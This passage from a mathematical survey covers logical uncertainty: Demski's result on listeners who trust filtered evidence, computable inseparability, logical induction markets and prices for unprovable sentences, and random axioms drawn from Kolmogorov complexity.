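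Patterns in the announcements do not change his expectations either. If the last thousand announcements were all implications chosen to discredit A, he still gives the next one the same weights as before. In the comments on the illustrated version, one reader compares him to someone who is shown only blue blocks from a mixed pile and never suspects that the next block will be blue. Demski and Garrabrant criticized the general approach a year later in *Embedded Agency*, writing that updating a Bayesian prior on whatever we prove doesn't capture mathematical intuition and conjecture very well, unless we restrict the domain and choose the prior carefully.

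Appel tried to fix the problem with patterns by adding random programs that read the announcements so far and accept or reject each possible next one. A program is dropped if it rejects something the source announces, so the remaining programs should come to reflect the patterns in its announcements. Appel offers only informal arguments that this works, and soon found that a program can accept every past announcement and then reject both A and "not A". The learner then has to drop that program, and so comes to expect that some rules which have always held will eventually fail. Learning the source's patterns also conflicts with computability. An algorithm can compute the learner's probabilities because A or "not A" is almost certain to turn up within a known number of draws, but a learner who understood a source of PA theorems would expect that, for many sentences, neither ever will.

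## Believing that the source of evidence is honest

Eisenstat's learner does not consider why it receives these theorems and not others. A more suspicious learner would, and to do so it would have to distinguish X from "the source says X".

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. Both statements are true, but he does not have to mention everything he knows. A buyer who updates on the stamp alone ignores the possibility that the arguer left out other signs. The buyer should update on the fact that an arguer hired to sell the box chose to mention the stamp.

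The same goes for a learner who gives Con(PA) probability 1/2 and hears, "If PA is consistent, then this digit of pi is even." Suppose one kind of speaker picks a digit without looking at it and announces the implication only if it is true. If PA is consistent, this speaker makes the announcement half the time. If PA is inconsistent, the speaker always makes it, so hearing it halves the odds of Con(PA). Another kind of speaker finds an even digit first and makes the announcement whether or not PA is consistent, so its announcement is no evidence about Con(PA). A learner who thinks both kinds equally likely will give Con(PA) a probability of about 0.334 after ten such announcements, and further announcements can never push it below 1/3. The learner who updated on the bare implications had fallen to 1/1,025 after ten.

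Modelling the speaker therefore looks like a cure for trolling. But a computable learner can't do it in full generality.

### Four conditions

Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, published in March 2020, considers a Bayesian listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker. The listener has probabilities for sentences and for reports of the form "the speaker claims X at time t". According to Demski, no listener can satisfy all of these conditions:

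- **Richness.** For every computably enumerable set of sentences, the listener gives some positive probability to the speaker listing that set.
- **Belief in honesty.** P(X | the speaker claims X at time t) = 1, whenever the claim has positive probability.
- **Minimal consistency.** P(X) + P(not X) is at most 1 for every sentence X.
- **Computability.** An algorithm can compute the listener's probabilities to any accuracy.

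Minimal consistency is much weaker than coherence. A listener who gives every sentence probability 1/2 satisfies it, although he recognises no theorems. If Demski had required coherence, the listener's probabilities would have been uncomputable from the start, whatever he thought of the speaker.

As stated, richness is a little too strong. It covers a speaker who says both "0 = 0" and "not 0 = 0", and a listener who heard both and believed the speaker was honest would have to give both sentences probability 1. This is easy to fix, because the proof needs only the hypothesis that the speaker recites the theorems of PA.

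### The proof

Demski labels the result "theorem" and "conjecture" at once, and his proof is a sketch, but the details are not hard to fill in.

Fix an algorithm that lists the theorems of PA, and suppose the listener initially gives probability 0.001 to the speaker reciting this list forever. Let q be the probability he initially gave to the speaker reciting the first n theorems and departing from the list later. After hearing those n theorems, his probability for the endless recital is 0.001/(0.001 + q). Any departure has to happen at some definite step, so q shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Once q is below 0.0005, he is more than 2/3 sure of the endless recital. (The speaker need not actually say any of this. The proof uses only the beliefs that the listener would have after hearing it.)

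Every theorem s has a definite place on the list, so the listener is more than 2/3 sure that the speaker will claim s at a certain time. Since he believes the speaker is honest, he must give s a probability above 2/3. If PA refutes s instead, then "not s" is a theorem and gets a probability above 2/3, so by minimal consistency s has a probability below 1/3.

An algorithm can compute his probabilities after the n announcements, because they are ratios of computable numbers. It can estimate P(s) to within 0.1 and answer "yes" if the estimate is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This algorithm always halts and answers "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence, which no algorithm can do.

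### Why no algorithm can separate theorems from refutable sentences

Logicians call two sets computably inseparable if no algorithm that always halts answers "yes" on all of one and "no" on all of the other. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites Raymond Smullyan's 1958 paper for the fact that theorems and refutable sentences are inseparable in theories like PA. This is stronger than saying that no such algorithm can tell theorems from all other sentences, because a separating algorithm may answer however it likes on sentences that are neither provable nor refutable. Imamura shows that letting the algorithm abstain on those sentences doesn't help either.

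The self-referring sentence that ruled out computable coherent probabilities also proves this. In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Scott Aaronson gives a proof that uses programs instead, and notes that Stephen Kleene's 1967 textbook contains much the same argument. A program may accept, reject or run forever. Aaronson's "consistent guessing problem" is to say "accept" if a given program accepts and "reject" if it rejects. If the program runs forever, either answer will do, but the guesser must still give one.

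No algorithm can solve this problem, for much the same reason that none can judge every Π1 sentence. A program could run the guesser to predict what the program itself will do, and then do the opposite.

An algorithm that separated theorems from refutable sentences would solve consistent guessing. Given a program, we would run the algorithm on the sentence "this program accepts". PA proves the sentence if the program accepts and refutes it if the program rejects, since in both cases PA can verify the whole run.

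Changing the theory rarely helps. *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (2022) extends the result to every consistent, computably enumerable extension of a very weak arithmetic called R, and *On Rosser theories* (2024) lists PA and ZFC among the theories it covers. In these theories the inseparability is "effective", meaning that an algorithm can take any proposed method for separating the two sets and produce a sentence on which the method fails. But some theories are decidable, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. A listener who heard only theorems of Presburger arithmetic could work out for himself which sentences the speaker would eventually claim.

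Separating theorems from refutable sentences is also easier than deciding which programs halt. Jessica Taylor answers a question of Aaronson's by showing that a consistent guesser is not, in general, enough to solve the halting problem (*The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, 2024). So the listener in Demski's proof must have uncomputable beliefs, but those beliefs need not be enough to decide which programs halt.

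### What honesty adds

One commenter on Demski's post doubted the proof, suggesting that a listener could be more than half sure that the speaker was reciting PA's theorems and still be wrong about what those theorems were. For example, the listener might give probability 0.01 to the speaker ever claiming some theorem T and 0.99 to the speaker claiming "not T". Demski replied that the hypothesis is a particular algorithm, which produces T at a definite time, perhaps a very distant one. A listener who gives that algorithm a probability above 1/2 must also give a probability above 1/2 to the speaker claiming T at that time. People often believe a hypothesis without having worked out its consequences, but Bayesian probabilities cannot represent this.

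The commenter then suspected that honesty was irrelevant, because the listener already can't be expected to foresee everything the speaker will ever say. This is partly right. Suppose the listener had to give a computable probability to "the speaker will claim s at some time". After enough of the recital, this probability would be above 2/3 for theorems and below 1/3 for all other sentences, so he could recognise theorems without assuming honesty.

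Demski's listener needs probabilities only for claims at particular times, and he can compute those by running the speaker's algorithm up to each time. He can also compute minimally consistent probabilities for sentences if nothing connects the sentences to the claims. But if he believes the speaker is honest, P(s) has to be at least as large as the probability that the speaker claims s at any given time, however distant, and he can't search all of those times.

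Demski conceded that readers who know his earlier work would do better to see the result as a limit on Eisenstat's prior. That prior meets the other three conditions, but it gives probability 0 to an endless recital of PA's theorems because it assumes that the source will settle every sentence. Demski's result shows that nobody can add the recital as a hypothesis with positive probability without losing some of the prior's other good properties. This explains much of Appel's difficulty in getting the prior to learn patterns.

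Demski's confusion about filtered evidence had led him to the result, and he still thought the result was a problem for the usual Bayesian treatment. His post gave no practical example of the failure. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023) tried to supply one from journalism, but a commenter wanted a mathematical definition and a proof. News readers can also look up a law or a court ruling, whereas Demski's listener cannot independently check most of what he hears.

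### Less than perfect honesty

Dropping the assumption that the listener is certain every claim is true does not by itself avoid the problem. Suppose that after any series of announcements, he gives X a probability of at least 0.9 if the speaker goes on to claim it. When he is 90% sure of the endless recital, he must give every theorem at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so every refutable sentence at most 0.19. The proof then works as before. Any fixed reliability above 1/2 is enough, since his confidence in the recital can be made arbitrarily close to 1. The same problem therefore arises for evidence that is only statistically sound.

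Another commenter proposed limiting how far ahead the listener has to trust the speaker. He blamed the word "ever" in the assumption that everything the speaker will ever say is true, and restated the problem with three characters. Bob asks Alice yes-or-no questions and rewards her for correct answers. Carol tells Alice questions and their answers. Perfect honesty means that any answer Carol will ever give to a question is correct when Bob asks that question. Alice may be unable to compute what this implies for Bob's next question, since Carol might not get to it for a billion years.

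A weaker assumption is that when Bob asks a question at time t, any answer Carol gives by time t + 1,000 is correct. Alice can use this if she can simulate Carol, but she still can't predict which questions Bob will ask, so she needs an "incomplete hypothesis" that predicts some observations and makes no prediction about the rest. Once she learns it, she correctly answers every question that Carol has already answered or will answer in the next 1,000 steps. The separation argument no longer applies, because at any time Alice has to be right about only finitely many theorems.

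Demski thought this was a radical departure, since Bayesians normally assume that observing X guarantees X. He also disliked that Alice cannot conceive of a perfectly honest Carol. He would rather have Alice suspect that Carol is perfectly honest and reason about that possibility with approximations. He suggested asking Alice for bets on what Carol would say if Carol ever reached a question.

In reply, the commenter gave Bob and Carol the same role. Each asks a question, lets Alice answer, and then reveals the right answer. Perfect honesty is now easy to use, because Alice only has to remember the answers she has heard. She can also learn to simulate Carol and answer each of Carol's questions as it comes. But she can't in general combine the two, and answer Bob today with something Carol will reveal in the distant future. This seems a fair description of what mathematicians do. They trust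 a theorem when they see it, and may predict fairly well what a colleague will prove next month, but they do not already believe everything the colleague's methods would eventually yield.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Richness may seem like the condition to drop, because Putnam argued in 1963 that no computable learner can learn every computable sequence. Gordon Belot sets out the argument and later work on it in *Mechanical Turkeys*. Putnam's argument resembles the earlier one against computable priors that cover every pattern. For any algorithm that predicts binary digits, another algorithm can generate a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the one predicted, so the predictor gets every digit wrong.

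A predictor that sometimes fails to answer can do better. Karlis Podnieks proved in 1974 that no such predictor makes only finitely many errors on every computable sequence, but in 1975 he showed that the error rate can still fall to zero on all of them. After n digits, his predictor runs roughly the first log₂ n programs in parallel until one of them reproduces those digits and supplies another. Each program can cause only one wrong prediction, so the predictor makes at most about 20 in the first million digits. But if none of those programs fits the digits so far, the predictor never answers.

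Belot shows that a computable Bayesian can imitate any such predictor, though he may have to keep his probability for the next digit very close to 1/2. He can become confident of his predictions only if a single program can generate all the sequences he can learn, and Putnam's argument shows that no program generates every computable sequence.

Even the knowledge that the source is an algorithm can be hard to use. Belot considers sequences that start with k zeros followed by a 1, where the kth program computes the whole sequence. A predictor can learn all of them, with one mistake each, by predicting 0 until the first 1 appears, counting the zeros, and then running the program with that number. A computable Bayesian can imitate this predictor, but Belot proves that a Bayesian who does so cannot give the computable sequences a total probability of 1.

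Demski's richness condition avoids Putnam's argument because it requires a positive probability for at least one way of listing each set, not for every computable sequence of announcements. The listing can be slow. For example, the kth speaker can run the kth program one step at a time, announcing each sentence that the program prints and saying "0 = 0" while it waits. One algorithm can simulate all these speakers, and together they list every computably enumerable set, apart from the extra "0 = 0". If the kth speaker has probability 2^(−k), the listener's probabilities for announcements are computable. He can learn to predict a recital of PA's theorems with growing confidence, but he has trouble deciding what to believe now about sentences that the speaker will reach later.

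The listener can escape by making the same concession as Laplace's learner, who expects the next case to pass but gives probability 0 to all cases passing. After hearing the first n theorems on the list, he gives probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to hearing the next one, and he thinks that if the speaker ever stops, it will stay silent forever. He becomes more and more confident of the next announcement but remains certain that the speaker will stop someday. If he treats any sentence that the speaker never settles as a coin toss, his beliefs are honest in Demski's sense and minimally consistent. They are also computable, since announcements in the distant future hardly affect them. After a million announcements, he gives probability of about 0.75 to a theorem in place two million on the list, and about 0.5005 to one in place one billion. If PA is consistent, neither Con(PA) nor its negation is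 on the list, so his probability for Con(PA) stays at exactly 1/2.

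## Logical induction and unprovable sentences

Eisenstat's learner and Demski's listener both apply Bayes' rule to the theorems they hear, but a logical inductor instead assigns prices to sentences and revises them every day. Its only requirement is that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited gains at those prices while risking a limited amount. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., revised 2020) gives an algorithm that meets this requirement and shows that many other properties follow from it.

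*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, introduces the subject with programs that act only if they find a certain proof within a time limit. Such a program either finds the proof or doesn't. The survey presents logical induction as one way to assign something like a probability to a statement that nobody has proved yet.

### The market

Each day, a computable process announces finitely many theorems of PA, and it eventually announces every one. On day n, for example, it might announce every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The learner then publishes a price between 0 and 1 dollars for each sentence. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the learner must buy and sell any number of shares at those prices.

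A trader is a program that takes all the prices so far as input, including today's, and outputs what to buy and sell. Its running time on day n is polynomial in n, so it can compute for longer on later days.

Bets on unprovable sentences never pay, so it was hard to say what would make any particular price wrong. *Logical Induction* deals with this by valuing shares that have not paid. The worlds remaining on a given day are all the ways of marking sentences true or false that obey propositional logic and make every theorem announced so far true. A trader's holdings have a value in each of these worlds. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all the worlds remaining on each day, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

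Suppose Con(PA) costs 60 cents and its negation costs 30 cents. A trader who buys one share of each pays 90 cents for a pair worth exactly a dollar in every remaining world. If the prices stay there, he can gain ten cents a day forever, although neither share will ever pay. So the prices of two unprovable sentences can be inconsistent with each other even when nothing will ever settle either sentence.

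Sentences about the prices themselves need one more rule. Let s be the sentence "the price of s on day 100 is below 50 cents". A trader who bought s that day at any price below 50 cents, and sold it at any other price, would always win. *Logical Induction* therefore requires trades to vary continuously with prices. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do nothing at some price in between. If we write one such sentence for each day, the price of each sentence on its own day approaches 50 cents as the days go on, and no trader can reliably tell which side of 50 cents it is on.

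### Computing the prices

The algorithm starts with a list of all polynomial-time traders. No algorithm can decide from a program's text whether it runs in polynomial time, but an algorithm can list every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stop each program after the number of steps its polynomial allows. Every polynomial-time trader appears on this list.

Next, the algorithm caps each trader's losses. For every whole number b, it makes a version of the trader that shrinks its trades whenever they could bring its total losses above b dollars in some remaining world. If the original trader would never lose that much, the capped version makes the same trades.

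The algorithm combines all these versions into one trader, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the kth trader with cap b. Only the first n traders on the list take part on day n, which keeps the calculation finite. The caps, multiplied by their weights, add up to 2 dollars, so the combined trader can never lose more than that. If any version makes unlimited gains, so does the combined trader.

The market still needs prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. Suppose there is only one sentence, and the trader buys x shares of it at price p, where a negative x means selling. The function that takes p to p + x, cut off at 0 and 1, is continuous because x varies continuously with p. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it therefore leaves at least one price unchanged. At that price, the trader either does nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, and none of these can make a profit. For example, a trader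 that buys 0.7 − p shares gets a price of 0.7, and one that buys a share at any price gets a price of 1. The theorem also applies to any finite number of sentences at once.

The algorithm only has to come close to such a point. On day n it searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Over all the days, the combined trader gains less than a dollar, so none of the traders in the combination exploits the market. The search is by brute force, and "Logical Induction" describes the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

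### Two earlier partial successes

Garrabrant had worked with other collaborators on two narrower problems. The first was the Benford test, from 2015. About 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with the digit 1, and the exact fraction is log₁₀ 2. The test uses a list of powers of 3 that grow too quickly for the learner to compute their first digits in time. A learner passes if its probability that the nth number on the list begins with 1 approaches log₁₀ 2. Garrabrant and his collaborators found an algorithm that passes, assuming the first digits on the list have no pattern that a faster method could use.

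The second was uniform coherence, which they later renamed inductive coherence. It concerns relations among sentences that are still undecided. If a fast program lists triples of sentences and PA proves that exactly one sentence in each triple is true, then the three probabilities for the nth triple must add up to nearly 1 by day n, for large n. Similarly, if each sentence on a quickly computable list implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence on day n must converge. The probability of a contradiction must also go to 0. These conditions are enough to make the limiting probabilities coherent. But the prior that satisfied them was the one that draws programs at random, and that prior seems to do badly even with a biased coin.

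A logical inductor's prices satisfy inductive coherence. They also approach the frequency of true sentences on any quickly computable list of decidable sentences that looks random to the traders. A list looks random if no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can select an infinite sublist with a different frequency of true sentences.

### What the criterion implies for unprovable sentences

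The price of every sentence converges, including those that PA leaves undecided. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was low and sell it whenever the price was high. The trader would make at least 20 cents on every swing and never hold more than one share, and so would exploit the market.

This also protects the learner against trolling. The theorem holds for any computable way of announcing theorems. The algorithm's prices on day n depend only on the theorems announced by then, so a computable opponent can even look at the prices before choosing the next theorem. The construction also limits the number of swings. The combined trader never gains a dollar, and the other traders cannot lose it more than 2 dollars, so the kth trader with cap b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. This bound can be enormous, because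 a trader whose program is 1,000 bits long might be around place 2^1000 on the list. The kth trader also does not start trading until day k.

The limiting prices are coherent. If the price of a theorem stayed at 0.9, a trader could wait until the theorem was announced and then gain ten cents a day by buying it. If PA proves that s and t are not both true, and the limiting price of "s or t" differs from the sum of the limiting prices of s and t, a trader can buy whichever is cheaper, "s or t" or the pair of s and t, and sell the other. His gain is the same in every remaining world, whether or not PA ever decides s or t.

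*Logical Induction* calls the next property non-dogmatism: the limiting price of an unprovable sentence is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that PA does not refute s but the price of s falls towards 0. A trader starts with a dollar and buys one share when the price drops below 1/2, another when it drops below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. After twenty purchases, he has spent less than a dollar and holds twenty shares. Since PA does not refute s, some remaining world always makes s true, and in that world he is more than 19 dollars ahead. He can never lose more than his dollar, but his possible gains have no limit, so he exploits the market. If PA did refute s, all the worlds in which s is true would eventually disappear, and he would lose what he had spent. A similar trader, who sells as the price rises towards 1, shows that the limit is below 1 if PA does not prove s.

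The definition of exploitation matters a great deal here. The traders who enforce convergence and coherence profit in every remaining world, so even someone who cares only about guaranteed profits should accept the arguments that use them. The trader who buys s as its price falls profits only in the worlds where s is true. If s is "PA is inconsistent", he becomes rich only in worlds with a nonstandard proof of 0 = 1. Someone who is sure that such proofs don't matter could reasonably say that a price of 0 for this sentence is not a mistake. The best reply is probably that a learner that assigns the sentence a price of 0 cannot consider what would follow if it were true. With positive prices, the learner can condition on any sentence that PA does not refute, and *Logical Induction* proves that the resulting prices form a logical inductor for PA with that sentence as a new axiom.

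*Logical Induction* also proves uniform non-dogmatism, which states that if a program lists infinitely many sentences that are jointly consistent with PA, their limiting prices all lie above some positive number. Non-dogmatism alone makes each of these limiting prices positive but lets them fall towards 0 along the list. For example, consider the tower of sentences in which the first is Con(PA) and each later one states that PA plus all the earlier ones is consistent. Each sentence implies the ones before it, so the limiting prices can only stay the same or fall as we go up. If the sentences are all true, uniform non-dogmatism keeps these prices from falling towards 0, so the learner gives a positive probability to the whole tower. In the same way, a logical inductor that starts with only the axioms of logic gives a positive probability to all the axioms of ZFC being true together, if they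 are consistent.

The limiting price of a sentence s also has bounds that depend on how complicated s is. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s, written in a language where no program is the beginning of another. If PA does not refute s, the limit is at least C × 2^(−K), where C is a positive number that is the same for every sentence. If PA does not prove s, the limit is at most 1 − C × 2^(−K). For a sentence with K = 100, the lower bound is about C × 10^(−30), which allows a limit that is practically 0.

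### Predicting facts that the axioms leave open

The simplest unprovable sentences are about things the axioms don't cover. We can add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, with no axioms for them, and let them stand for the results of an infinite sequence of observations. The limiting prices then give a probability to every finite string of results.

*Logical Induction* compares these probabilities with the universal semimeasure, which is closely related to Solomonoff's prior. The semimeasure gives each string the probability that a universal computer fed with random bits will print something that begins with that string. It is called a "semimeasure" because the computer may stop printing, so the probabilities of a string's two continuations can add up to less than the string's own. For some positive constant C, which is the same for strings of every length, the limiting price of every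 string is more than C times its probability under the semimeasure. So however long the observations continue, the probability the semimeasure gives them can't exceed their limiting price by more than a fixed factor.

The semimeasure has no such guarantee in return. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be all the sentences of arithmetic, and consider the theory that, for each n, bₙ is true exactly when sₙ is. This theory is consistent with PA and a program can list its axioms, so by uniform non-dogmatism the limiting prices give a positive probability that the observations spell out a completion of PA. The semimeasure gives this event probability 0, because otherwise a computer fed with random bits would have a positive chance of printing a completion, which is impossible.

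Conditioning the limiting prices on observations raises the probability of a generalisation, but only up to a limit that can be below 1. Suppose the language has a predicate for "toss n lands heads", again with no axioms. In one theory, all tosses land heads. In a second, toss 0 lands heads, toss 1 lands heads, and so on for every ordinary number, but some toss lands tails. The second theory is consistent because the exception can have a nonstandard number. Both theories have positive probability. If these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.002, a learner who sees only heads approaches a probability of 0.01/0.012, or about 0.83, that all tosses land heads. More tosses cannot raise it above that, because the second theory also implies heads on every toss that anyone could observe.

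### Every case of Con(PA), but not Con(PA)

Con(PA) is the sentence that for every n, no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has n or fewer symbols. A logical inductor assigns high probability to each case long before it can check it. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, the price on day n of "no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1. If the price instead kept falling below, say, 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly profit by buying a share and holding it until the deductive process lists the sentence as a theorem.

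The rule "believe until a counterexample appears" also gets all these cases right, so this alone is not impressive. But that rule keeps treating an inconsistent theory as consistent until somebody finds the contradiction. If a fast program lists inconsistent theories, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, even when the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then. A logical inductor for PA also learns to expect no short contradictions in ZFC, if ZFC is consistent, although its only evidence is theorems of PA.

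The price of Con(PA) still has a limit below 1. If the limit is 0.8, the other 0.2 belongs to completions of PA in which a nonstandard object codes a proof of 0 = 1, and the announcements never contradict these completions. A trader who is certain that PA is consistent might buy a share of Con(PA) for 80 cents every day. After 100 days he is 20 dollars ahead in the worlds where PA is consistent and 80 dollars behind in the others. Both kinds of world always remain possible, so his potential losses grow without limit and he does not exploit the market. The trader who bought s as it fell towards 0 succeeded because the falling price let him keep adding shares without limit while spending less than a dollar in total.

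### Why the argument about Π2 sentences no longer works

Sawin and Demski showed that a learner who becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence comes to disbelieve some true Π2 sentences. Logical inductors avoid this by never becoming certain of the unprovable Π1 sentences. An example is the sentence ψ, whose probability fell to 0 under the earlier learner. For a logical inductor, ψ says that for every n ≥ 1, the price of ψ is below 1/n on some day after day n. Since the price converges, ψ is true exactly when its limiting price is 0.

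We assume that everything PA proves is true, so PA refutes no true sentence. If the limiting price of ψ were 0, ψ would be true, but non-dogmatism would imply that PA refutes it. The limit is therefore positive, so ψ is false.

Since ψ is false, there is some n for which the price of ψ is at least 1/n on every day after day n. For that n, the claim about the price is a true Π1 sentence, and certainty about it forced the earlier learner into a contradiction. PA cannot prove this sentence, because it would then also refute ψ. The logical inductor can doubt the sentence, and coherence requires its doubt to be at least the limiting price of ψ. It therefore ends up with some confidence in a false Π2 sentence and incomplete confidence in a true Π1 sentence, which seems much better than complete disbelief in a truth.

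### The criterion does not choose the number

Non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of Con(PA) away from 0 and 1, but the logical induction criterion allows any value in between. For example, we can multiply any logical inductor's odds on Con(PA) by 1,000 every day without changing its conditional prices given Con(PA) or given ¬Con(PA). The result is still a logical inductor for PA, but if the old limit was 0.5, the new one is about 0.999.

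The new prices also satisfy the criterion. Suppose a trader exploited them. A second trader could then copy its trades in the old market, with stakes 1,000 times larger if PA is consistent than if it isn't, by trading in sentences of the form "s and Con(PA)". The larger stakes exactly offset the lower odds, so these trades are fair at the old prices. The second trader's results would be the first trader's multiplied by 1,000 in worlds where PA is consistent and by 1 in the others, so it would exploit the old prices, which no trader can do. (The argument needs small repairs for days when the old prices are incoherent.) Dividing the odds by 1,000 instead gives a logical inductor whose limit is about 0.001.

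Bayesians already accept that two people can have different priors and that coherence doesn't determine which of them is right. But they usually hope the evidence will bring the two together, as Gaifman and Snir proved it does under certain conditions. Here, even if the process lists every theorem of PA, one logical inductor's price for Con(PA) will still converge to 0.999 and the other's to 0.001. Both will also, in time, be nearly certain of every case that anyone could check. So we can learn something about the algorithm from its limiting price for Con(PA), but very little about PA.

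### Everything comes from one set of axioms

The criterion requires the announcements to be consistent, but not true. If PA is consistent, so is PA plus "PA is inconsistent". When a logical inductor is given the theorems of this second theory, its probability that PA is inconsistent converges to 1. It also learns to assign low probability to any particular search finding the inconsistency. All the theorems about logical inductors still hold for it, and no polynomial-time trader can exploit it, because the announcement of the false axiom ruled out the worlds in which PA is consistent.

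Sound evidence rules out this example, but PA's theorems are sound evidence and they leave Con(PA) open. We could switch to a process that outputs the theorems of ZFC, which proves Con(PA). The learner's probability for Con(PA) then goes to 1, but the same problem arises for the consistency of ZFC. The learner could also condition on Con(PA) and become a logical inductor for the stronger theory. This is coherent, but so is conditioning on the negation, and we have to choose between them on other grounds.

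The learner can come to expect each search for a contradiction in PA to fail and still give Con(PA) a very low probability, as the logical inductor with a limit of 0.001 shows. A human mathematician would count the learner's success with these cases in favour of Con(PA), but *Logical Induction* has no theorem that the probability of a general arithmetical sentence rises as its cases pass.

### No deadline

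No computable function bounds how long it takes a logical inductor's price for a theorem to get close to 1. Suppose one did. Then, for any sentence s, we could search for a proof of s in PA and also for a day on which the price of s is lower than the bound allows for a theorem. If PA proves s, only the first search succeeds. If it doesn't, the limiting price is below 1 by non-dogmatism, so the second search eventually succeeds. We could therefore decide which sentences are theorems of PA, which no algorithm can do.

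The criterion does not guarantee anything about a particular day either. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because any finite number of bad days gives traders only a limited profit. Because the limiting prices are coherent, no algorithm can compute them, so they are not the computable probabilities that Mercier and colleagues were looking for. The criterion does make the learner correct errors that traders could otherwise profit from forever. Such an error eventually becomes apparent if the sentence is decidable, but for an unprovable sentence considered alone, neither 0.999 nor 0.001 is an error of this kind, so waiting longer would not help even if we knew how long to wait.

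### Trading only in questions with answers

To avoid bets that never pay, one could open the market in a sentence only after the process has announced a proof that PA settles it. "The 10^100th digit of pi is odd" would qualify easily, since a known calculation finds the digit. The market in Con(PA) would never open. PA does not settle Con(PA), so if PA proves only truths, it does not prove that it settles Con(PA). The process would also never announce that the market will stay closed. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof in PA that some sentence is unprovable would also establish Con(PA), which PA cannot do.

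This restriction rules out less than one might expect. Traders can use any method to choose their trades, so a trader could assume Goldbach's conjecture and make money on its instances for individual even numbers, without a market in the conjecture. The argument that the learner comes to expect no short contradictions in PA also needs trades only in sentences that a finite search can settle. It still works as long as the market identifies such sentences by their form and opens trading in them at once.

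But the learner would assign no probability to Goldbach's conjecture until somebody proved that PA settles it, which might not happen before somebody proved or refuted the conjecture itself. It would also lose the observations b₁, b₂, b₃, …, because PA neither proves nor refutes them, and so it could no longer be compared with the universal semimeasure. Someone who wants probabilities only for questions that a known procedure can answer might accept these limits. The restricted learner is no use to a mathematician who wants to know how confident to be in Con(PA), although the unrestricted market, which allows almost any probability for it, is not much more helpful.

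## Random sampling as evidence for unprovable sentences

A logical inductor given only theorems of PA never learns whether Con(PA) is true. Coin tosses, a different source of evidence, can supply true sentences that PA does not prove, with as small a chance of error as we like, but which sentences they supply depends on how the coins land.

### Strings with no short description

The complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. Complexity depends a little on the programming language, so we use an optimal one. This means that, for any other language, our shortest program for a string is longer than that language's by at most a fixed number of bits.

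Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2^(n−c) − 1 programs with fewer than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string, so the fraction of n-bit strings with complexity below n − c is less than 2^(−c). Suppose we toss a coin 1,000 times, write the results as a string x, and assert that x has complexity at least 980. The probability that this assertion is false is below 2^(−20), which is less than one in a million. The assertion is also a Π1 sentence, since it means that no program shorter than 980 bits prints x and stops, however many steps we allow.

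Gregory Chaitin proved in 1971 that PA can prove a string's complexity is above n only for n up to some fixed bound. Consider a program that searches through all PA proofs for one showing that some string has complexity above a million, and then prints that string. The program contains the rules for checking proofs and the number one million, which takes only 20 bits. Suppose the whole program is 50,000 bits long. If the search succeeded, the printed string would have complexity at most 50,000, and PA would have proved a false Π1 sentence. PA cannot do this if it is consistent, so the search never succeeds.

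The same argument works for ZFC or any other consistent theory that extends PA and has checkable proofs, though the bound may differ. A thousand tosses may be too few to exceed the bound for PA. If the search program has 50,000 bits, a million tosses are more than enough.

No algorithm could replace the coins, because an algorithm that produced a true sentence of this kind for every bound would give a short description of the strings, as the proof search would.

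### Adding the results as axioms

Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, ask what we can prove if we add such sentences to PA. They start with an error budget ε, such as one in a thousand. If the current theory proves that at most a fraction δ of a finite set lacks some property, we may pick a member at random, add the axiom that it has the property, and deduct δ from the budget. For each sentence from 1,000 tosses, δ is less than one in a million, so a budget of one in a thousand covers a thousand of them.

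The probability that a false sentence ever gets into the theory is at most ε, so this evidence is statistically sound. If the strings are long enough, Chaitin's theorem implies that the evidence also includes sentences PA cannot prove.

However, the procedure is unlikely to settle a particular sentence that PA leaves undecided, such as Con(PA). Bienvenu and colleagues prove that if the procedure has a probability greater than ε of proving a sentence, then PA proves that sentence without any random axioms.

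The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a single axiom comes from 1,000 tosses, and Con(PA) follows from "x has complexity at least 980" for at least 2^980 strings x. PA proves, by counting short programs, that fewer than 2^980 strings have complexity below 980, so it also proves that at least one of these strings x has complexity at least 980. PA may not prove which one, but Con(PA) follows in every case. So PA proves Con(PA), which is impossible if PA is consistent. Therefore fewer than 2^980 strings can yield Con(PA), and the chance of tossing one of them is less than one in a million.

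With several axioms, we apply this argument at each step. If the first axiom has error bound δ₁, at most a fraction δ₁ of its possible outcomes let us prove the sentence. After any other outcome, the sentence is still unprovable, so at most a fraction δ₂ of the second step's outcomes let us prove it. The total chance of proving the sentence is at most the sum of the error bounds, which is at most ε.

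Some of the successes are also worthless. If we are unlucky and the axiom is false, PA refutes it, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including Con(PA).

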